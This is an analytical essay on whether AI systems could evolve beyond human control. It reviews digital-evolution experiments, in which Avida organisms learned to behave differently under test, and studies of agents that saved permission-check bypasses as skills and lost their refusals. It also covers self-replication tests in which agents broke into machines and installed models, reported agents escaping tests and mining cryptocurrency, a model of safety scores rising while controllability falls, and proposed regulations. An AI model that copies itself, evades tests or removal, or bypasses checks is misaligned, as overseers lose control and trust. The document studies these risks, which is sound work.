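In the ecosystem scenario, selection favors being useful to people only if it helps a system spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in their abstract, posted on The Living Library, that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

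AI would not need high intelligence to resist human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but still manipulates the mammals it infects. Self-copying AI would not need to be hostile either. The institute argues that an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival.

Such evolution could run much faster than the biological kind. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles built at the forge, but a copy of an AI agent can inherit everything it has acquired, including its memories and the tools it has written. AI systems can also design an improvement instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Code can pass between separate lineages too, when a developer merges two models or an agent copies a tool from a public repository. Bacteria swap genes in a similar way, which helps antibiotic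 resistance spread.

Boudry and Friederich conclude instead that as developers share improvements across lineages, the lineages become less distinct and natural selection has less effect on any one of them. Both effects could occur together, because a good trick for avoiding detection would still have to arise only once before others could copy it.

Müller and colleagues suggest that deception could shift AI evolution from selection controlled by people, as in a breeding programme, to selection outside their control, as in an ecosystem. Deception gives AI leverage over people, especially when the AI can act on its own, and this leverage could help it gain further abilities, including self-copying. They disagree with Boudry about how close current systems are to this shift.

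### Experiments with digital organisms

Biologists and computer scientists have observed uncontrolled evolution on a small scale for decades. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. He started it with one program of 80 instructions. Soon there were programs of only 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Ray had not written these parasites. They spread because shorter programs take less time to copy. Other programs then evolved resistance, and some exploited the parasites in turn.

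*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes a similar contest in more detail. In the system it studies, Stringmol, a program copies whichever neighbouring program it binds to, with occasional errors. The researchers placed programs on a grid, with no task or score, and ran the system 20 times for two million steps. Parasites appeared almost at once, and 12 of the 20 populations died out.

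In one surviving population, the copying programs evolved a delay that slowed all copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. Later they evolved a check that blocked partners lacking a certain piece of code. New parasites soon appeared that passed the check, because they were mutated copiers and had inherited the code. After further rounds of this, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. But once parasites were rare, copiers gained nothing from their elaborate defences, so selection favoured efficiency again until parasites came back.

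*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a third case, in which organisms behaved differently under test. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms in a system called Avida from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates in the main population began to climb. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and to stop replicating there.

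Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to use their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, at random, so some got through each test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

These organisms were far simpler than a language model and could not tell that they were being tested. Playing dead spread because the programs that did it survived. The experiments are therefore good evidence that selection can produce exploitation and evasion without intent. They are weaker evidence about AI products, because nobody was breeding Tierra's programs to be useful, and Avida's story is an anecdote about one system. Boudry also points out that all such organisms have stayed inside the virtual worlds researchers made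 for them.

### Agents that lose their safety training

Later versions of a language-model agent can inherit a fault through something as simple as a saved note. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that both bypass a permission check to finish a task. One keeps no record of this. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, receives a high score and uses the skill again. If developers later train a model on that agent's work, the model may also learn to bypass permission checks. An evaluator that looks only at finished tasks will keep favouring this behaviour.

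*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changes when agents learn from their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts, while the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers then sent the agent harmful programming requests, with and without those strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

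Training can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on problems they generated, and every one became less safe. They also trained two models this way for 200 steps, checked them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own mistakes stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

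Past success also led agents to make harmful choices. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent could look back at earlier actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had previously earned good feedback, even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The researchers had written these histories themselves, but they report similar results when agents built up their own histories in simulated conversations. Agents that took tools from outside also failed to identify and reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time.

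Selection between lineages can't explain the losses, because these agents changed over time without a population of rivals competing to leave copies. The failure also differs from the one Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has lost a restraint its developers wanted, but it obeys its user more than before and has not begun to resist correction. Shao and colleagues do give some support to the negative covariance in the worked example, because safety declined during a process meant to improve performance. But they measured refusals and unsafe acts, and did not test whether anyone could still stop or correct the agents.

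### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. People killed dogs that attacked humans, or refused to breed from them, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. The philosophers expect the same of AI, since customers want obedient products and developers will try to weed out deceitful ones. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

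Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not favour selfish AI. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood kinds of failure, whereas AI could fail in ways that nobody has listed. They still see no reason why a wide range of uses would favour selfishness, since each use has its own tests and requirements.

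Boudry similarly replies that attackers and platforms that breed AI for hacking or for holding attention are still breeders, and that the harm comes from their aims. He adds that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the old crops and breeds, and that such variety among breeders makes it less likely that everyone would end up with the same selfish type. This is a good reply to the claim that decentralised selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about safety, since AI that criminals bred to evade controls would be hard to control whatever one calls the process.

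If some AI escaped and bred freely, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In Stringmol, however, most populations died out, many because fast-copying parasites overran them early. The species alive today descend from ancestors that survived their parasites, so judging from them may lead us to underestimate the danger when a new kind of parasite meets hosts without defences.

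The hardest objection for the domestication view is that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and behave well only while they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich reply that this reasoning is close to circular, because a system would need selfish motives before it had a reason to hide them. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response.

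Avida is a counterexample to the charge of circularity. Its organisms had no motives to hide, yet they evolved to evade the test because it removed those that didn't. But Ofria eventually responded effectively. He noticed the problem because he could see replication rates in the main population as well as in the test, and he could measure the trait he wanted to control.

### Whether breeders can measure control

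In the worked example, selection of 0.2 on controllability was enough to keep it steady. Domestication corresponds to this selection in the equation, which assumes that developers can observe controllability and select for it directly. Dog breeders came close to that because a dog that bites people shows its temperament, but AI developers have to rely on test results.

The example can include this difference, again with made-up numbers. Suppose developers still apply selection of 0.5 to capability, but apply the other 0.2 to a safety test score instead of to controllability itself. The score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with actual controllability, so it is informative but imperfect. It also has a covariance of 0.2 with capability, because more capable systems are better at working out what the testers want. The equation then gives these changes per generation:

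| Trait | Change |
|---|---|
| Capability | +0.54 |
| Safety test score | +0.30 |
| Actual controllability | −0.10 |

Developers would see both numbers they track improve while the AI became harder to control. They could hold controllability steady by doubling the selection on the test score, but a rising score would give them no reason to. If the score had no covariance with controllability, no amount of selection on it would help.

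Boudry cites the claim that successive AI models have done better on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and takes this as a sign that domestication works. He also argues that deception puts a model at a disadvantage, since laboratories retrain models that show it. Both are good arguments if the tests track actual behaviour well. If they don't, retraining removes only the deception that testers can recognise. Gong and colleagues recommend building security checks into selection so that unsafe shortcuts never reach the next generation, but this too works only for shortcuts that the checks detect.

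Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour without understanding how it works inside, but points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Plant breeders managed too, although Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties by accident. A poisonous potato makes somebody ill soon after the meal, and the grower can stop planting it. But an AI system with a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs could be copied many times before anybody saw it fail.

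## How close current AI systems are to evolving without human control

For AI to evolve outside human control, five conditions would have to hold at once:

1. AI systems copy themselves without human help.
2. The copies obtain computers to run on.
3. Enough copies survive people's attempts to remove them.
4. Copies inherit changes that arose in earlier copies.
5. Some inherited changes help a copy spread better than its rivals.

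A population of programs that cop
ies itself, finds computers to run on and survives attempts to remove it can persist, as a computer worm does. It evolves only if its members also inherit changes that affect how well they spread. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, similarly argues that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they replicate entirely without human intervention and keep getting better at it.

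### Copying without help

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) made an early and widely reported claim that AI could already copy itself. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to start a second copy of themselves on the same computer. A trial succeeded if the copy worked, ran separately from the original and stayed running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program that ran its own model.

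The setup gave the models a lot of help. Each one started in a folder containing its own code and weights, and a scaffold (software that connects a model to tools) let it run commands and prompted it to plan several steps ahead. The models were also told to replicate, which BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* treats as the main caveat. In another test, a system copied itself just before it was shut down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to.

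A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, accepts that the models Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves and adapted to errors, but says they fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. It also raises the question of how much the scaffold contributed. OpenAI and Google had used similar methods on their own models and reported failure. Pan and colleagues had improved the scaffold, which may explain some of the difference.

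In 2025, the same group reported a 70 per cent success rate with a smaller Qwen model, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). That model also had direct access to the machine that would receive the copy. Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, removed this advantage by requiring their agents to break into a second machine before installing a working model on it.

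| Model directing the attempt | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead, because outsiders cannot download the weights of Claude or GPT. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model. The improvement was still fast, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later.

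Some copies made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread to three more machines, on three continents in all, in under three hours, after which the researchers stopped it. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. With one attempt at each copy, a chain of copies would reach the third about once in a thousand tries.

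These machines were easy targets because the researchers had built each with one simple weakness and no defences, and had told the agent where to find it. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who expected much less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

### Whether systems try it unasked

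The ability of AI systems to replicate themselves matters less if they never do so without being told to. Air and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. They also describe *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under the kind of operational pressure a system might face when running a service. These findings can both be true because the study put models in a situation where more copies would help with the job.

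AI agents have also taken resources they were not given. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that, according to researchers linked with Alibaba, left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* called this functional self-preservation and replication. METR investigated the attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. Such incidents give people less reason to trust that agents will stay where they are put, but an agent that steals computing time or information has not thereby reproduced.

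### Obtaining computers

AISI tests the component skills of self-replication separately, using 86 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built RepliBench, concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measured success rate for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

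Such scores are easy to over-read. The best model in the original RepliBench study had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on each attempt would meet that standard, since

$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx 0.52.$$

AISI also cautions that a model that passes every component task might still be unable to replicate from start to finish. It found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance by using the websites of companies that rent it out, but much weaker at setting up copies and keeping access.

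An AI system with money could rent computers. METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale this way, and estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market in one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR was estimating how much money is available to steal, and had not seen an agent do it. A system could also take over other people's computers, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports a research prototype that ran on computing power obtained this way.

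The machines could be outside a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap household devices for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In a separate test, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, 15 television boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a larger model. They produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

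Zhou and Freeman then tested whether a model could spread across eight simulated devices with deliberately weak security. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. This means it did not copy itself either. None of the smaller downloadable models completed the sequence alone.

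If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and Zhou and Freeman think small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. The forecast also depends on success in a simplified test carrying over to real devices. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated fully autonomous spread across real household devices.

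### Surviving removal

A self-copying population lasts only if the average copy leaves more than one successor before somebody removes it. At the 6 per cent success rate of the third copy in the Palisade tests, a copy would need about 17 attempts to leave one successor on average. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take about as long, 17 attempts would take less than a day. Finding 17 suitable machines is harder, because few computers on the internet have powerful enough chips and can also be broken into. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

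Household devices are far more numerous but much slower. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on such devices to take days to double. Suppose it doubles every three days when nobody interferes. New copies then appear at a rate of

$$\frac{\ln 2}{3}\approx 0.23$$

per existing copy per day, and the population grows only if the average copy survives longer than $1/0.23$, or about 4.3 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be too slow.

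O'Reilly expects defenders to do better against AI, because moving 100 gigabytes of weights to every new machine would be hard to miss. This argument is strong for large models on monitored networks, but weaker for small models on television boxes that nobody monitors. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by conventional malware, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. No published experiment has tested a self-copying model against people who spent weeks actively trying to remove it.

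### Inheriting changes that help a copy spread

In the Palisade experiments, each copy received the same weights and, in the longest chain, the same original instruction. Copies differed in how the previous agent had set them up, but nobody showed that later copies inherited these differences or spread faster because of them. The falling success rates along the chain are not evidence of selection, since each copy faced a different target.

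Changes pass from one generation to the next in systems that people run, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a self-copying agent could pass them on in the same way without retraining its model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from early 2026, discusses agents that copy only their instructions and files and rent the underlying model from a company. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that such an agent could rewrite its instructions at will and switch models almost as easily. The agent would need little computing power of its own, but the company providing the model could cut it off. The essay also describes a project that promised to host agents beyond any human's control. It says the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version might appear within a year.

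Nobody has reported an AI model whose self-made copies changed, passed the changes on and displaced other copies as a result. Parasites in the Tierra simulation did all of this, but the simulation provided copying instructions and a place to run.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have suggested that the Darwin Gödel Machine brings AI closer to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of the commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry objects that people still control which agents reproduce. *PNAS* published Müller and colleagues' reply to the shorter version in July 2026.

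Boudry also rejects Müller and colleagues' comparison with a "Wuhan moment". He argues that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in the wild, whereas people have always controlled the breeding of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach humans, and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

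Müller and colleagues' most concrete evidence that the danger is close comes from replication experiments. They cite Pan's 2025 work as an example of self-replication without explicit prompting, and the Palisade study as an example of unauthorised self-copying. "Unauthorised" is misleading, because the Palisade researchers told the agents to break in and make copies. Müller and colleagues concede that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", and claim only that it allows a transition to uncontrolled evolution.

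In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry judges domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, even house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised. He is right about today's AI, which is more domesticated than cats because people control how it is copied. He adds that a model that appears to deceive people gains nothing from it, since its success doesn't affect how many copies of it exist. But this would stop being true as soon as models made and kept their own copies, and their ability to copy themselves has improved quickly.

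How much warning people would get depends partly on the length of a generation. Boudry expects that a drive for dominance, unless someone programs it, would arise only after thousands of generations of blind selection. A thousand generations would take three to six weeks at 30 to 60 minutes per copy, or about eight years at three days per copy. These figures are not forecasts, because the faster one assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, and AI agents that can redesign their own code may need far fewer generations than animals do. Because the range is so wide, the absence of evolution today is weak evidence of how much time people would have to respond.

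### The precautionary argument

Müller and colleagues think regulators should act before that uncertainty is resolved. They cite the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the danger from AI, but argue that because some experts think society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

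In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that the principle covers the harm a technology might do but leaves out the harm of going without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more of them. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to predict what an AI would want.

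Müller and colleagues ask for more than the Rio Declaration supports. The declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, so a regulator would still have to weigh what each measure prevents against what would be lost by adopting it. A rule based only on the worst outcome leaves out that comparison and could justify banning almost anything that frightens one qualified person enough.

Boudry's examples are also weaker than they seem, because a country can restart a vaccination programme after a few weeks but may not be able to recall a population of self-copying programs that evolves to evade each attempt to remove it. This difference favours acting early to prevent the release of such programs, since releasing them has few benefits. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on that measure. Restricting laboratory research as a precaution is harder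 to justify, because that research also produces useful results.

### What would mark the change from copying to evolution

An AI worm could spread in the wild without evolving, since every copy might be identical. To show that it was evolving, investigators would need to find copies made by other copies, with a change that no person had introduced. They would also need to show that descendants inherited the change and left more surviving successors because of it. If the same change became common in several separate lineages, luck would be a less likely explanation. Investigators could then run versions with and without the change in a sealed network and measure which spread faster.

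Investigators would also have to rule out the possibility that people were making the changes, since criminals who update their malware also produce a series of improving versions. The criminals' new versions would trace back to an outside source, while those in an evolving population would trace back to earlier copies. The lineage records that Rana and Singh recommend are therefore useful for detection. But nobody will have kept such records for an escaped population, so investigators would have to reconstruct its family tree from captured copies.

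Evolution among AI copies could be well under way before anyone noticed. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has an inherited advantage that increases its numbers relative to the others by 10 per cent a day. Its descendants would take about 48 days to reach 1 per cent of the population and another 48 to reach half. Investigators who examined 100 random copies on day 30 would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding any with the advantage. If they waited for proof of evolution before raising an alarm, they would probably be too late to prevent it. They could look for an earlier sign, such as a population of AI copies outside any laboratory that, without human help, keeps replacing the copies people remove.

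## What a restriction on evolutionary AI research would forbid

None of the best-known proposals would ban evolutionary methods by name. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control the copying of AI systems, and other researchers want conditions on releasing them. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, whatever the method. The same evolutionary program could therefore be legal under one proposal and illegal under another.

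### Copying, inheritance and selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would regulate each part of the evolutionary loop separately. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they would gate replication by requiring a person to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. They would treat model variants as genetic material, recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them. To reshape selection, developers would routinely test for deception so that deceptive variants do worse than honest ones. None of these three measures would by itself stop a laboratory from running an evolutionary search. The researchers also want licences, staged releases and audits. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, lists preserving the benefits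 of powerful AI among their aims.

Copying is hard to regulate because AI companies use software that automatically starts and stops large numbers of identical copies of a model as demand rises and falls, and no person could approve each copy. A usable rule would let somebody approve the automatic procedure once and would require new approval only when a system starts a copy outside it. But then nobody would look at most of the copies, so the rule would not provide the complete control that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research demands.

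If the rule on inheritance covers only adapters and merged models, it would not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known self-modifying system. Its agents pass on only code, tools and prompts, not changes to the model.

### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh object that regulators can't apply any of these measures until they know which systems are evolvable enough to need them. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks. The assessor would look for five properties:

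- **Copying:** the system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- **Inheritance:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass on.
- **Variation:** something changes what the system passes on, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools.
- **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, users' attention, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants over others.
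- **Access:** the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

Supporters of a restriction cite Continual Harness as a reason for urgency. In this method, an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run, and its underlying model can change too. The agent at the end of the run would be quite different from the one assessed beforehand.

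Developers of "high-impact agentic systems" would have to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. That list would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rana and Singh also set conditions for release. A system must not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Its variants must carry signatures that the developer can revoke, and must run in a sandbox. An independent party must log its riskier tool use. The system must also pass shutdown tests, fixed in advance, that check whether people can still correct it in unfamiliar conditions.

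Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. They don't specify how many of the five properties a system needs, or how strongly it must have them, before the controls apply. "High-impact" also needs a definition. The sandbox condition is awkward for commercial agents because many need outside access to work, as an agent that books flights needs access to an airline. In practice a regulator would have to list what each agent may reach, and the protection would depend on that list.

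These conditions mostly concern what leaves the laboratory. A developer who kept proper records could go on evolving agents in a sandbox.

### Safety work before deployment

Sheth and colleagues, replying to critics, deny that development of open-ended AI "should be broadly constrained", and their paper's title mentions only deployment. But their position statement says the risks must be addressed "before further development", which sounds like a moratorium. Their proposals are more limited. They want governments to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, companies to test their oversight before deployment, and funding bodies to pay for safety research. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

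Their main argument for new kinds of audit is that a safety certificate can expire. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time $t$ expects from an artifact $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm a regulator will accept. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

The same system produces an acceptable artifact first and an unacceptable one later. The formula describes the easier version of this problem because it estimates both risks from what is known at time $t$, so an auditor who looked far enough ahead would detect the second risk. In the harder version, the estimate stays low but the later artifact does harm anyway, and no audit at time $t$ would help.

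Sheth and colleagues give an example from OpenClaw, an agent program that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. According to the report they cite, nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An audit on the day of installation would have missed these instructions because the agent had not yet added them.

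### A ban defined by results

Scher and colleagues do not name any evolutionary method when they explain their research ban, so it would cover such methods only because of their effects. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible and would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They also expect that it might later have to include other approaches to AI if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

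The ban would clearly cover some evolutionary research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances in algorithms as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about alternatives to deep learning that might need far less computing power. People who evolve learning algorithms are often looking for such advances and alternatives. The Brighter Side of News describes AutoML-Zero, a system that evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Rediscovering old ideas does little to advance AI, but a search that found an important new one would clearly fall under the ban.

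The ban also covers research that makes the treaty harder to verify, and evolutionary work could do that without making any model more capable. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could therefore use slow connections to prevent training. This safeguard would stop working if somebody used evolutionary methods to find a way to train well over slow connections.

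Medium-sized training runs, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, would face a stricter test. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, such as those on a published list. A newly evolved training method would not be on the list until somebody added it, even if it were harmless.

### Five systems under the same rules

The five properties and the proposed rules are easier to compare when applied to five example systems. The first is a program that designs an antenna by altering wire shapes at random and keeping those that perform well in a simulator. The second and third are AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The fourth is an artificial-life simulation, such as Tierra or the one in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, where cells on a grid inherit genomes over 1,000 generations and the researchers set no objective. The fifth is an imaginary agent that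 keeps a record of its past work, edits its own instructions and has the money and passwords to rent servers.

| System | Copying | Inheritance | Variation | Selection | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna program | Inside the program | Wire shapes | Random changes | Simulated reception | None |
| AlphaEvolve | Inside the program | Candidate programs | Gemini rewrites them | User's evaluator | Whatever the evaluator allows |
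| Darwin Gödel Machine | Inside the sandbox | Code, tools, prompts | Agents rewrite their code | Benchmarks | Restricted |
| Artificial-life simulation | Inside the simulation | Genomes | Usually copying errors | Survival | None |
| Persistent agent | On rented servers | Memory, instructions, tools | It rewrites them itself | Income, users, avoiding removal | Internet, cloud, payments |

All five systems have the first four properties in some form. A regulator who simply counted properties would give the antenna program four out of five and rate it nearly as worrying as an agent that can spread across the internet. The important differences are where the copies run and what they can reach. Rana and Singh's proposal would spare the antenna program because it isn't a high-impact agent, but the five properties do little to identify it as one to exempt.

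The next table applies the proposed rules to the same systems. The proposals don't discuss these cases, so each entry is an interpretation of the rule.

| System | Approval for self-deployment | Rana and Singh's conditions | Audits before deployment | Ban on advancing general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna program | Permitted | Outside the rule | Permitted | Permitted |
| AlphaEvolve | Permitted | Permitted, perhaps with records | Permitted, perhaps with an audit | Depends on the problem |
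| Darwin Gödel Machine | Permitted | Permitted with lineage records | Permitted in the laboratory | Probably prohibited |
| Artificial-life simulation | Permitted | Outside the rule | Permitted | Permitted unless it advances general AI |
| Persistent agent | Each self-deployment needs approval | Release prohibited | Testing and an audit first | Probably permitted with an existing model |

The treaty would allow some uses of AlphaEvolve and forbid others. Using it to arrange spheres in 11 dimensions would be legal. Google also used it to shorten Gemini's training, which would be forbidden as research into making AI development more efficient. Inspectors would have to know what problem the user had set, because the software is the same in both cases.

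The broadest proposal, a treaty by Scher and colleagues, does not include the narrowest, a rule against self-copying. Scher and colleagues aim the treaty mainly at training and research, and want people to be able to keep using existing AI. They write that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. The treaty would probably prohibit further work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents never left a sandbox, but allow an agent to copy itself from server to server if it ran an existing model. A government that feared escaped populations of agents as well as superintelligence would need a separate rule on self-copying.

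### Why the research is hard to define

A general ban on open-ended research would need a definition of open-endedness. The formal definition by Hughes and colleagues depends on the observer, so a statute that used it would have to specify an observer, and that choice would decide many cases. Whether a system counts as open-ended can also change during a run, as it did with the agent AdA, so a laboratory could not be sure at the start whether it needed permission.

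Because the definition requires learnability, a ban based on it would also exempt some of the systems people have most reason to fear. A system whose products were useful, dangerous and far beyond human understanding wouldn't qualify as open-ended if the observer were human. The ban might exempt the Darwin Gödel Machine too, since its tasks are fixed.

Sheth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using "open-ended AI" loosely. They include language-model agents that only partly meet the formal definition, because memory and self-modification can create the same risks in a weaker form. A loose definition is sensible for a research agenda, but a court would need to know how much memory or self-modification brings an agent under the restriction.

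A ban that defined evolutionary AI research by variation and selection would cover too much. Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far the weights move at each step. Suppose a developer trains 50 small models with different settings, keeps the five best, alters their settings slightly and trains 50 more. This is ordinary engineering, but it also meets any textbook definition of evolution. If the developer instead chose all the new settings at random, nothing would pass from one round to the next and the procedure would not be evolutionary. The ban could therefore apply only because the developer used one round's results to choose the next round's settings.

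Competition between commercial models has the same ingredients, as Boudry accepts in Quillette. He and Friederich think domestication and natural selection differ in degree. This describes the range of cases well, but it gives a legislator no obvious place to draw a line.

Naming evolutionary algorithms in the law would make the ban too narrow in another way. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use "open-ended search" for any process that keeps producing innovations, including those that improve a network by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in ordinary training. They argue that the evolutionary and gradient-based versions share the same core. A developer could switch from evolutionary algorithms to gradient descent and keep most of what worried the legislator.

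### Control and creativity

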